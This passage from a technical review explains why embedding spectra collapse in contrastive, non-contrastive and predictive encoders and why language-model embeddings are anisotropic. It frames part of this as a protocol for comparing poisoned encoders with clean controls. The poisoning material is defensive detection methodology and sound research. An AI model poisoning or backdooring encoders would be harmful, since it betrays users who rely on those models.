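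Comparing two encoders on shared PCA axes also requires them to share a coordinate system. A poisoned encoder fine-tuned from the clean one usually keeps roughly the same coordinates. Two encoders trained from scratch may differ by an arbitrary rotation, so researchers can compare only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, such as eigenvalues and effective rank.

### Curves and clusters

A circle has one degree of freedom, the angle, but it needs two axes, and its participation ratio is 2. More convoluted curves need more axes. The closed curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 20t, sin 20t has 40 equal eigenvalues, although the single number t determines each point on it.

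Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, looked for such a curve in nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first two principal axes explained about 94% of the variance, and the usual plot appeared to show a cluster. Marchetti also used t-SNE, which maps data so that neighbouring points tend to stay together, and persistent homology, which detects loops. Both suggested a ring, which has one degree of freedom. This evidence is not conclusive, because t-SNE showed the ring with cosine distance but not with ordinary Euclidean distance. Whether or not these data form a ring, PCA typically gives at least m + 1 dimensions for data on a curved m-dimensional surface.

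Clusters inflate PCA's dimension count too. Ten clusters that are all the same distance from one another spread equally along nine axes, even if the points within each cluster have merged into one. An encoder could therefore lose every distinction between members of the same class while its embeddings still look nine-dimensional. The count can also fall without any loss of information. Straightening an arc into a line reduces the count from two to one, but all the points remain distinct.

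Measuring dimension within small regions helps identify these cases, though it brings back the problem of too few points. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* tests three local methods on artificial data with added noise. TwoNN, a popular method based on distances to the nearest neighbours, overestimated the dimension because of the noise. The uncorrected participation ratio underestimated it because each region held few points. The corrected ratio recovered the true value as the regions shrank.

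### Small variances that matter

PCA ranks directions by variance, but a direction with little variance may carry a distinction that the next network needs. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) tested this on ELF, a diffusion model that generates text. ELF works with the 512-dimensional vectors of a T5 text encoder, then decodes them into words. Du and Ma kept only the largest principal axes of these vectors, discarded the rest and mapped the result back to 512 dimensions.

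In one test, all the words in each text were shuffled, and the average of the encoder's vectors over the shuffled text was compared with the average over the original. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.777 at full rank and 0.966 with 32 axes, so with 32 axes shuffling barely changed the encoder's output. Much of the information about word order must have been in directions with less variance. But the cosines may exaggerate the loss. A PCA projection normally keeps the mean, so removing any variance makes the shared mean a larger part of each vector and raises the cosines.

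The decoder's behaviour is stronger evidence. With 128 axes, the vectors kept 64.8% of their variance and the decoder still produced most of its original word choices. With 64 axes, its output matched the original choices 93.8% of the time, and with 32 only 47.8%. Removing more than a third of the variance therefore had little effect, but going from 64 axes to 32 cut the agreement by about half. Du and Ma point out that they deleted directions from an already trained encoder. Their result doesn't show how well a model would do if it learned to use 32 dimensions from the start.

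Embeddings can also have a healthy spectrum but lack useful information. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) trained a network on 57,903 scientific articles, each divided into parts such as claims, methods and results. The network had to predict the embedding of a hidden part from the other parts. Its embeddings had an effective rank of 18 to 47 out of 128, and a linear classifier could identify an article's field with 87.1% accuracy. But using the network's predictions to search for the hidden part among all the articles worked no better than chance, while averaging the input features of the visible parts worked almost perfectly.

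The network had kept the wrong distinctions. Differences between articles accounted for 86.05% of the variance in the input features but only 0.39% in the trained embeddings, where the type of part, such as method or result, accounted for 99.61%. The predictions used for the search had an effective rank of only 1.9. Measuring only the embeddings would have missed this, because their effective rank was higher. A study of poisoning should therefore count the directions in which embeddings vary and also test whether the encoder still separates the concepts in question.

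### A protocol for comparing encoders

Any further training can change an encoder's spectrum, so a difference between a clean encoder and a poisoned one doesn't show that the poison caused it. The comparison needs control encoders fine-tuned from the same weights, for the same number of steps, on harmless data, and it needs several because ordinary training runs differ. *When the World Lies* (2026) compares four poisoned world models with seven independently trained clean ones. On clean data, three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal range of the clean models on every metric, and the fourth was a clear outlier. A study with only one model of each kind could have found an effect or no effect, depending on which poisoned model it used.

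Bootstrap intervals show how much a result depends on the choice of prompts. The researcher repeatedly draws prompts at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score. Rabby and Auer did this 2,000 times for their search results. With spectra, a resample's effective rank tends to be too low because the resample typically contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, and repeated prompts add no new directions. It is safer to draw the same prompts for both encoders each time and report an interval for the difference between them.

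A sound comparison would follow these steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the pooling method and the threshold for "collapse" before computing any results. Use the same prompts for every encoder and the same number in each neighbourhood and each group of unrelated prompts.
2. Centre each group on its own mean. Report the total variance and the length of the mean vector.
3. Plot all the eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale without normalising them. Check whether a single coordinate dominates the leading axes, and state the formula behind any effective rank.
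4. Use one shared set of axes for scatter plots, and report how much variance the plots leave out.
5. Give bootstrap intervals for the differences between encoders. If many prompts come from a few templates, resample the templates, because variants of one template are not independent.
6. Compare the change in the poisoned encoder with the changes in several benignly fine-tuned controls, both near the target and among unrelated prompts.
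7. Test whether the encoder can still distinguish the neighbouring concepts, for example with a retrieval task.

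## Why do encoders trained on clean data lose dimensions, and what prevents it?

Encoders can lose dimensions without any tampering, so a steep spectrum is not evidence of an attack. The standard example is the SimCLR encoder that Jing and colleagues trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its training included negative pairs, which push different images apart, yet its output had almost no variance along some of its 128 directions. To find out why, they replaced the network with linear models simple enough to solve on paper and found two separate causes.

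### Augmentation that outweighs the data

The first model has a single layer. An input x becomes the embedding z = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights, and augmentation adds random noise to x. Training minimises a contrastive loss based on squared distances. If each training step is infinitesimally small, the weights follow a differential equation:

dW/dt = WX, with X = Σ₀ − Σ₁

Σ₀ and Σ₁ are weighted covariance matrices of the inputs:

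Σ₀ = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ

Σ₁ = Σᵢ (1 − αᵢᵢ)(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)ᵀ

Σ₀ describes how images differ from each other, and Σ₁ describes how two copies of the same image differ. The weights α come from the loss and are larger for pairs whose embeddings are close together.

If X stays constant, the solution is W(t) = W(0) exp(Xt). Training multiplies the weights along an eigenvector of X with eigenvalue λ by exp(λt), so they grow if λ is positive and decay if it is negative. With λ = −0.5, for example, 0.7% of the original weight is left at t = 10. The embedding therefore loses every input direction along which augmentation produces more weighted variance than the data does.

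Jing and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which W was a 16 × 16 matrix. The inputs had equal variance in all 16 directions, and the augmentation noise affected only eight of them. When the noise was strong enough, some of the singular values of W vanished.

Augmentation is partly meant to cause this kind of loss. SimCLR distorts colours so that the encoder can't match two copies of a photograph by colour alone. If the distortion changes colour more than colour varies between photographs, a linear encoder will discard colour completely. That is harmless for telling cats from dogs, but it makes it harder to judge whether fruit is ripe.

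### Small directions that fall behind

With mild augmentation, all the eigenvalues of X are positive and the single-layer model keeps all its dimensions. Deeper networks can still lose some, as Jing and colleagues showed with two linear layers, z = W₂W₁x.

Any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values. During training, the axes along which the first layer produces its output gradually line up with the axes along which the second layer stretches its input. Each singular value σ₁ of the first layer then has a partner σ₂ in the second, and the two grow together:

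dσ₁/dt = σ₁σ₂²g

dσ₂/dt = σ₂σ₁²g

Here g is vᵀXv, where v is the input direction that the pair acts on. Each singular value grows at a rate proportional to itself times the square of its partner, so directions that start small grow slowly.

Suppose g is 1 for two directions. In one, both layers start with a singular value of 0.2, and in the other, both start with 0.1. When the first direction's singular values reach 1, the second's have reached only 0.115. If the inputs have equal variance in both directions, the ratio of the embedding variances rises from 16 to about 5,800. In a single-layer model with the same g for both directions, the ratio wouldn't change.

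If X never changed, the second direction would catch up later. But the weights α between different images shrink as their embeddings move apart, which can make X smaller and slow the growth before the second direction catches up. In a simulation with two 16 × 16 matrices, the smallest few singular values stayed far below the others.

Jing and colleagues call this mechanism implicit regularisation, because gradient descent tends towards a low-rank solution even though no term in the loss encourages one. They describe the resulting embeddings as low-rank, but their equations only show that some directions grow more slowly than others. As long as g is positive, a singular value that starts above zero keeps growing, so the collapse is soft rather than a strict loss of rank.

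### What the linear models leave unproved

The theorem about strong augmentation assumes that X is constant, but in real training X depends on the embeddings through the weights α, so it changes as W changes. The theorem about alignment assumes that X stays positive and that the final singular values are all different. Jing and colleagues chose starting weights with clearly different singular values for their simulation, and they note that ordinary random starting weights would align only in groups.

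The models also leave out much of SimCLR, including activation functions, momentum, weight decay and the scaling of embeddings to length 1. They augment inputs by adding noise, which is quite different from cropping a photograph. Jing and colleagues say their theory extends to deeper and nonlinear networks, but that what counts as "strong" augmentation in a nonlinear network would depend on more complicated properties of the data and on the network's capacity. The SimCLR spectrum alone doesn't show which mechanism removed dimensions, or whether both did.

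More recently, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) argue in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* that contrastive training's resistance to collapse is "self-limiting". As embeddings converge on one direction, all their cosine similarities approach 1. Every negative is then about equally close, so the loss no longer favours any particular direction for pushing them apart. The repulsion therefore weakens as the embeddings collapse, which is when it is most needed.

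### Why the layer before the projector keeps more dimensions

The SimCLR spectrum came from the output of the projection head, or projector. Jing and colleagues also examined the encoder's 2,048-number output, which collapsed only when they trained without a projector. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier labeled ImageNet photographs from the encoder's output after 100 epochs of training.

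| Projector during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Linear, restricted to rotations and reflections | 52.2% |
| Linear, diagonal, trainable | 60.2% |
| Linear, trainable | 61.1% |
| Linear, low-rank, fixed | 62.3% |
| Linear, low-rank and diagonal, fixed (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Two layers, nonlinear, trainable | 66.5% |

The projector helps because the loss acts only on its output. If a linear projector ignores some direction of the encoder's output, the loss puts no pressure on that direction, and the encoder can keep using it. The projector can also discard whatever differs between two copies of an image, such as colour, so that the encoder doesn't have to. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) gives discarding these differences as one of the two purposes of its projector.

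The linear rows of the table fit the theory of alignment. If neighbouring layers line up on their own, the encoder can learn any rotation the projector would have provided, so a projector that only rotates should be almost useless. A diagonal projector, which only stretches the existing axes, should then do nearly as well as an unrestricted one. Both predictions held to within a percentage point. The theory also implies that a trained projector becomes low-rank, so Jing and colleagues tried making it low-rank from the start.

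The result, DirectCLR, has no trainable projector and passes only the first few of the 2,048 coordinates to the loss. The other coordinates still carry useful information because the encoder is a residual network, in which each block adds its input to its output. The training signal enters the last block through the first few coordinates, spreads to all the coordinates as it passes back through the block's nonlinear layers, and trains the features that the block receives. The block then adds these features to its output, so they reach all 2,048 coordinates.

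A nonlinear projector still outperformed DirectCLR by 3.8 percentage points. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse, and that DirectCLR relies on the encoder's last block to act as a nonlinear projector.

The encoder's output can be more collapsed than the projector's. In the world models that Sun and colleagues studied for *SADL*, the encoder's output had an effective rank of about 15 after one epoch, while the projector's had about 20. The projector used batch normalisation, which subtracts the average of each batch, so adding the same vector to every embedding in a batch didn't change the projector's output. No loss computed on that output could therefore shrink the large component that all the embeddings shared. *SADL* added a loss term that acts directly on the encoder, and this raised both effective ranks to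 about 53. An analysis of collapse therefore has to specify which layer it measures, because a good spectrum at the projector doesn't guarantee a good one at the encoder.

### Keeping variance up and correlation down

Encoders can also avoid collapse without negative pairs. Hua and colleagues trained encoders without them, using the squared distance between an image's two embeddings as the loss. The final loss was 0.00 for the encoder that collapsed completely, 7.01 for the one that collapsed to a line and 39.04 for the one with uncorrelated axes. The encoders with higher losses were more accurate. A loss that rewards only agreement between embeddings favours collapse, because an encoder can match two copies of an image on one well-chosen number much more easily than on 128 uncorrelated ones.

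Hua and colleagues prevented complete collapse with batch normalisation, which subtracts each axis's average within the batch and then divides by its standard deviation. Small changes undid the protection. Adding a constant of 0.1 to each variance before dividing cut accuracy from 70.85% to 34.47%, because an axis with little variance could then stay small. Letting the network learn its own scale for each axis cut accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

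They used whitening to remove correlations. Whitening rotates each batch onto its principal axes, divides by the standard deviation along each one and rotates the batch back, so that its covariance matrix becomes the identity matrix. This requires a full-rank covariance matrix, so they whitened groups of axes separately. Correlations between groups could remain, but changing the groups at random reduced these correlations and raised both the rank and the accuracy.

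The VICReg method of Bardes and colleagues has similar goals but uses penalties in the loss. One penalty is the squared distance between the two embeddings of an image. The other two apply to each batch of embeddings:

variance term = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Varⱼ + ε))

covariance term = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

Varⱼ is the variance along axis j, C is the covariance matrix, d is the number of axes, and ε is a constant of 0.0001. The variance term penalises any axis with a standard deviation below 1, which prevents complete collapse. It uses the standard deviation rather than the variance because the gradient of the variance shrinks towards zero as the embeddings come together, so the penalty would be too weak to push them apart. The covariance term penalises axes that vary together, which prevents dimensional collapse.

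Both terms are needed because each can be zero when the embeddings have collapsed. If 128 axes each had a variance of 1 and every pair had a correlation of 0.99, the variance term would be zero, but the covariance term would be about 124. If all the embeddings were identical, the covariance term would be zero, but the variance term would be close to its maximum. Bardes and colleagues give the distance and variance penalties a weight of 25 each and the covariance penalty a weight of 1.

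The covariance term comes from an earlier method, which Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, built around a cross-correlation matrix. Entry Cᵢⱼ of this matrix is the correlation between axis i for one copy of each image and axis j for the other copy. The loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

with λ = 0.005. The first sum makes each axis respond in the same way to both copies. The second makes different axes carry different information. Because correlations are already normalised, shrinking the embeddings doesn't lower the loss.

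Zbontar and colleagues tested variants of this loss by training for 300 epochs on ImageNet. The full loss gave 71.4% accuracy. Without the second sum, accuracy fell to 57.3%, probably because the axes could then duplicate one another, as in the line that Hua and colleagues found. Without the first sum, it fell to 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes, because nothing then connected the two copies. Replacing correlations with covariances and also removing batch normalisation from the projector's hidden layers gave 53.4%. Removing the hidden-layer normalisation alone barely changed accuracy, so most of that drop came from losing the fixed scale that correlations provide.

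These penalties depend on how well a batch represents the whole dataset. After centring, two embeddings always lie on a line, so every encoder appears to have collapsed in a batch of two. Larger batches reduce this problem but don't remove it. Even if all the true covariances were zero and all variances were 1, random sampling alone would make the VICReg covariance term about 4 with the default batch of 2,048 images and 8,192 axes, and about 130 with 64 images.

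*IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) addresses this for medical scans, which can be so large that only one or two fit in memory. Each training image has its own anchor, a vector kept throughout training. A penalty pushes all the anchors in the dataset apart, and the encoder learns to place each image near its anchor. The repulsion therefore doesn't depend on which images share a batch. The paper reports stable training even with a batch size of 1, and higher-rank embeddings than competing methods produced with small batches.

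### Matching a Gaussian distribution

Removing correlations doesn't determine what shape the cloud of embeddings should have. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue for an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with a bell curve along every direction. Their method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns to predict the embedding of one view of an input from the embedding of another view. Without a safeguard, the network can predict perfectly by giving every input the same embedding.

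Part of their argument concerns linear classifiers and regressions trained on the embeddings. In ordinary linear regression, the total uncertainty of the fitted coefficients is proportional to the sum of 1/λₖ, where the λₖ are the variances along the principal axes. For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when all the variances are equal. Four axes with a variance of 1 each give a sum of 4, while variances of 3.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 25. For two kinds of nonlinear predictor, Balestriero and LeCun show that the Gaussian is the best of the distributions with equal variance in every direction. These results assume that the embeddings' eventual use is unknown. A particular task may well favour some directions over others.

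Comparing a cloud with a Gaussian directly is expensive in many dimensions. Their regulariser, SIGReg, compares it one direction at a time:

1. Pick a set of random directions, for example 256.
2. Project every embedding in the batch onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers per direction.
3. Measure how far each list is from a standard bell curve.
4. Average the results, add the average to the loss and pick new directions for the next training step.

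The third step uses the Epps–Pulley statistic:

N ∫ |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

where N is the number of embeddings, φ(t) is the average of exp(itu) over the projected values u, exp(−t²/2) is the value this average would have for a standard bell curve, and w(t) is a weighting function. If the projections match in every possible direction, the whole distribution must be Gaussian. A finite set of directions can't guarantee this, but the set changes at every step. In one experiment, 16 directions that changed each time worked better than thousands of fixed ones.

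In practice, SIGReg can miss a collapse. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 embeddings confined to part of a 64-dimensional space, then adjusted them to score as well as possible on SIGReg. Embeddings that used only 48 dimensions passed as Gaussian every time, and those that used 32 passed 90% of the time.

The reason is that a random direction is a mixture of lost and surviving dimensions. If r of d dimensions survive with equal variance and the average variance is still 1, the variance along random directions has a spread of

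2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

where spread again means a variance. For 48 of 64 dimensions this is 0.010. The sampling error in a variance measured from 256 embeddings has a spread of about 2/256, or 0.008, which is nearly as large. Using more directions doesn't help, because neither number depends on how many there are. A batch of 1,024 embeddings cuts the sampling error to 0.002, and SIGReg then detected the missing dimensions.

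Das and Chaudhari designed these batches to pass, so their experiment shows what SIGReg can't rule out but doesn't tell us what training normally produces. But they also measured the participation ratio of real LeJEPA embeddings, which was far below the number of dimensions throughout training.

Their alternative compares the angles between all pairs of embeddings. When N embeddings span only r dimensions, the average squared cosine between them can't be lower than (N/r − 1)/(N − 1). For 256 embeddings in 48 dimensions, the minimum is 0.0170. Embeddings drawn from a true Gaussian in 64 dimensions would average 0.0156, with a standard deviation of only about 0.0001, so the difference is easy to detect.

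They also dispute the Gaussian target. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of an embedding is independent of its direction. But the part of the LeJEPA loss that pulls views together is lower if ambiguous images, whose views disagree, have short embeddings. Length then depends on direction, because ambiguous images tend to lie between classes. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SIGReg reached 78.92% accuracy and a stricter version of the Gaussian target reached 79.98%. Dropping the requirement that length and direction be independent raised accuracy to 81.00%. Spreading directions evenly seems to have helped, but forcing the embeddings to be exactly Gaussian did not.

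Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, take a related approach within SimCLR. Their encoder gives each image a distribution of possible embeddings, and a penalty pulls every distribution towards the same standard Gaussian. They report less dimensional collapse. The penalty would be smallest if all images had that same distribution, so the contrastive loss still has to keep them apart. Random samples from the distributions vary in every direction whatever the images contain, so the means are better for detecting collapse.

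### What drives collapse in predictive models

*Drive vs. Decay* explains why some JEPAs collapse early in training and others don't. It analyses a linear model with three parts: an encoder that receives an input with some features hidden, a predictor, and a target encoder that receives the whole input. The target encoder's weights are a moving average of the encoder's weights. If both encoders output zero for every input, the prediction error is zero and the weights stop changing. Whether the model collapses depends on whether a small departure from this state grows or shrinks.

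In each direction, a drive γ makes the departure grow and a decay σ makes it shrink. The drive is stronger when the visible features predict the whole input well. The decay depends on the variance of the visible features and on the size of the predictor's weights. The growth rate λ satisfies

λ² + (β + σ)λ + βσ(1 − μ) = 0, with μ = γ/σ

where β is the speed at which the target encoder follows the encoder. If μ is greater than 1, one solution is positive and the direction grows. If μ is less than 1, the direction dies away. Changing β affects how fast this happens but not which of the two happens, so in this model a slow target encoder can delay a collapse but can't prevent it.

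The equation also shows why large initial predictor weights are risky. Doubling the weights doubles the drive but quadruples the decay, which halves μ. *Drive vs. Decay* tested this in more than 800 training runs on tabular data. In the simplest models, with most features visible, switching from small to large initial weights cut the average effective rank of the embeddings from 16.3 to 5.9 and normalised accuracy from 0.872 to 0.586.

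The number of directions with μ above 1 limits how many dimensions can emerge. A version of this count predicted the final effective rank well on two datasets (correlations of about 0.91) and less well on a third (0.62).

In the linear model, SIGReg and the VICReg variance term both weaken the decay, so a direction can grow even if μ is slightly below 1. Weight decay on the encoder strengthens it. Starting with a predictor that passes its input through almost unchanged also avoids excessive decay. In a small-scale test on ImageNet, a standard model had an effective rank of 107 and an accuracy of 25.2%. Adding SIGReg raised these to 186 and 29.2%, changing the predictor raised them to 189 and 31.7%, and doing both raised them to 207 and 32.2%. The proofs cover only linear models near the collapsed state, so the evidence that the theory applies to image networks comes from experiments like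 this one.

SIGReg doesn't always keep the rank high. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained small image encoders with several combinations of losses and measured the effective rank of the projector's 256-dimensional output. All the runs in the table except the first also included predicting hidden parts of the image. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

| Loss that pulls two views together | SIGReg | Effective rank | Accuracy |
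|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no prediction | Yes | 7.3 | 21.2% |
| Squared distance | No | 164.5 | 38.7% |
| Squared distance | Yes | 9.4 | 49.2% |
| Contrastive | No | 167.7 | 51.6% |
| Contrastive | Yes | 87.5 | 55.0% |

SIGReg gave an effective rank of only 9.4 with the squared-distance loss, compared with 87.5 with the contrastive loss. Giakoumoglou and colleagues attribute the low rank to the squared-distance loss pulling embeddings together more strongly than SIGReg pushed them apart. Increasing SIGReg's weight raised the rank but lowered accuracy.

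SIGReg reached an effective rank of only 7.3 even when it was the only loss, so an imbalance between losses can't be the whole explanation. The weakness that Das and Chaudhari found is also an unlikely cause. By their formula, a cloud with nine equal axes out of 256 would have a spread of 0.21 in its variances, far above the sampling error of 0.004 for the batches of 512 used here. SIGReg should have detected the collapse easily, so the failure was probably in how training responded to the collapse.

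The effective rank of 164.5 in the table's second row is also puzzling, because Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe that run as collapsed and their plot of its spectrum shows a few dominant eigenvalues. The comparison between the two runs with SIGReg doesn't depend on that figure, but we can't tell from the table whether adding SIGReg to the squared-distance loss raised or lowered the rank.

In these experiments, encoders with a higher effective rank were sometimes less accurate. Adding SIGReg to the contrastive loss nearly halved the effective rank but improved accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Replacing SIGReg with VICReg's variance and covariance terms raised the effective rank to 248.4, almost the maximum of 256, but lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 51.1%.

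## Is variance concentrated on a few axes always a defect?

Concentrated variance is not always a defect, since the encoder with the highest effective rank wasn't always the most accurate in the runs by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. Language models that no one has attacked often have very uneven spectra, strong shared mean directions, or both. A poisoned text encoder with a steep spectrum may therefore have inherited it from the clean encoder.

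### Common words, rare words and a shared mean

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) studied 300-dimensional word vectors from word2vec, GloVe and similar methods, which give each word one fixed vector. In every set they tested, the mean vector's length was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' average length. After they subtracted the mean, about 10 of the 300 principal axes had far more variance than the rest. The two axes with the most variance largely reflected how often a word occurs.

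Mu and Viswanath then removed the mean and the top two or three axes, which ordinary PCA compression would keep. Across seven datasets of human similarity ratings, agreement between the vectors and the ratings rose by an average of 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, although GloVe lost 2.6 points on one dataset. The concentration had been distorting the cosines, but the vectors still contained the information about meaning, and this simple correction made it easier to use.

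Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, found a stronger effect in networks trained to predict the next word. Their models used weight tying, which means the same table of word vectors is used both to read words and to predict them. Most of the vectors ended up in a narrow cone, so they shared a strong mean direction.

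Rare words offer an explanation. The network summarises the preceding text as a vector h and scores each word by the dot product of h with that word's vector w. Whenever some other word turns out to be the correct one, a training step changes w by

Δw = −η p h

where p is the probability the network gave to the wrong word and η is the learning rate. This pushes w away from h. A common word is often the correct answer, and then it moves back towards h. A rare word receives almost nothing but pushes away. If the summaries h have a direction in common, all the rare words move the opposite way together. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tested this by freezing the vectors of rare words during training, which reduced the problem for common words too.

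The effect varies widely among recent models. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors for tokens (word pieces) in six language models. It was 0.45 in the small SmolLM2-135M and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B, but only 0.02 in Qwen3-32B and 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3-Base. Shravan lists the last two as the only models without weight tying, which fits Gao and colleagues' account, but they are also much larger than most of the others.

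Shravan also describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than most of the other models because its mean vector has a length of 21.99, compared with 0.35 for Llama. But the average cosine between its vectors is only 0.05. If the vectors have similar lengths, this implies a typical length of about 98, so the mean is 22% as long as a typical vector. The same calculation gives 36% for Llama, so GPT-OSS-120B has a longer mean because its vectors are longer, even though their shared direction is weaker.

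### Self-attention and learning dynamics

Rare words can't be the whole explanation. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports high average cosine similarity in at least one layer of every model it tested that reads characters or bytes, though such models have no long list of rare words. Similarity was also high in speech models, averaging at least 0.2 in every layer. But some vision transformers and most convolutional networks had low similarity in all layers.

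Godey and colleagues suspect that the shared direction comes from self-attention, the operation that lets each position in a text draw on the others. Self-attention compares queries with keys, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Attention is "sharp" if a few positions receive most of the weight. When the researchers added the same vector to every input of an untrained transformer block, longer vectors made attention sharper. In a BERT model they followed through training, the average query and average key gradually lined up, in either the same or opposite directions, while attention grew sharper. They propose that training favours sharp attention and that this produces the shared direction.

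A component shared by all keys adds the same amount to every score for a given query, which doesn't change the softmax output. A shared component can therefore sharpen attention only when it is in the queries, where it magnifies existing differences between keys. The BERT results don't establish which change caused the other.

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embeddings, which they define as embeddings spread uniformly around the origin. Since these models are transformers, self-attention may encourage embeddings to share a direction but doesn't force them to.

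A more recent explanation is that training amplifies directions that are already strong. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) first compared each token's vectors at successive points in training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position than rare ones (a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency). The relationship was weak or absent in two EuroBERT models, with correlations of about −0.2 and 0.1.

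The theory assumes that the embeddings around a given point lie on a curved surface. At a small distance t from that point, the surface departs from its tangent plane by an amount proportional to t². If t is 0.1 and the curvature is 1, the departure is only about 0.005. Training updates the next layer's weights in proportion to how far its inputs extend in each direction, so directions in the tangent plane get much larger updates than directions outside it. Later layers come to rely on the tangent directions, which increases the imbalance. Frequent tokens also increase it because they keep t small.

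Bernas and colleagues tested the theory on ten language models. They ran PCA on each model's activations from early in training and compared the gradients along the leading axes with those along an equal number of other directions. Early in training, the leading axes often had at least ten times as much squared gradient per direction as the others. The gap usually narrowed later. In the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, for example, the ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6.

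These results fit the theory but don't show that curvature matters. The gradient for a layer's weights is a sum of products between inputs and error signals, so it tends to be larger along directions where the inputs vary more. A cloud of points with the same spectrum but no curvature could therefore produce a similar gap. The feedback part of the theory is better supported. Strong directions grew faster than weak ones in the two-layer linear networks that Jing and colleagues analysed.

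It's less clear how far this applies to the text encoders in image generators. Godey and colleagues found extremely high cosines in T5's decoder, but image generators use only its encoder. Du and Ma's results suggest that variance in T5's encoder is moderately concentrated, with a quarter of the axes holding nearly two-thirds of it. None of these studies measured CLIP's text encoder. CLIP learns by matching captions to images and has no output layer for predicting words, so the rare-word mechanism doesn't apply directly, though the explanations based on attention and feedback still could.

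### Does a higher rank make an encoder better?

Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe on the assumption that a good encoder uses many directions. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) traces this reasoning to Cover's theorem (1965), under which adding useful directions can make classes easier to separate with a flat boundary. On this view, a low-rank encoder wastes capacity that a later task might need.

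Arputharaj and colleagues tested RankMe and several other measures on 260 trained image models. For each of six main datasets, they computed the measures from the encoder's output and fitted a linear classifier to the same output. The table shows Spearman correlations between the measures and the classifier's accuracy. A correlation of 1 means that the models come in the same order on both, and −1 means the opposite order. The second column gives the lowest and highest correlations within four architecture types (ConvNeXT, RegNet, ResNet and ViT).

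| Dataset | RankMe, all models | RankMe, within architectures | RankMe divided by number of dimensions, all models | Intrinsic dimension, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.24 | 0.60 to 0.90 | −0.14 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 0.38 | 0.63 to 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 (flowers) | 0.09 | 0.36 to 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.76 |
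| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | 0.55 to 0.80 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Across all the models, RankMe predicted accuracy only weakly, and on Flowers-102 the correlation was not statistically significant. Within a single architecture, it predicted accuracy much better, with significant correlations in 23 of 24 cases. It therefore makes little sense to use RankMe to rank a ResNet against a vision transformer, but using it to compare two ResNets seems more promising.

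However, much of the correlation within architectures may come from size. A model with more output dimensions can reach a higher RankMe, and such models are often larger and more accurate for other reasons. Dividing RankMe by the number of dimensions removed the overall correlation on most datasets and reversed it on EuroSAT. Among the 63 RegNets, the correlation on CIFAR-100 went from 0.90 to −0.54, because the more accurate models tended to use more directions in total but a smaller share of their available dimensions.

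The share of directions in use was more informative for self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels and are prone to collapse. Among 32 such models, RankMe divided by the number of dimensions had correlations of 0.61 on CIFAR-100, 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.56 on Places-365, but no significant correlation on the other three datasets. These results give some support to the view that low rank wastes capacity, mainly in the kind of training for which Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe.

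The most consistent predictor of accuracy was a low intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the embeddings lie. Arputharaj and colleagues estimated it with TwoNN. Intrinsic dimension correlated negatively with accuracy and RankMe correlated positively, which is possible because a curved surface with few intrinsic dimensions can extend along many principal axes. The more accurate encoders tended to place images on surfaces of this kind.

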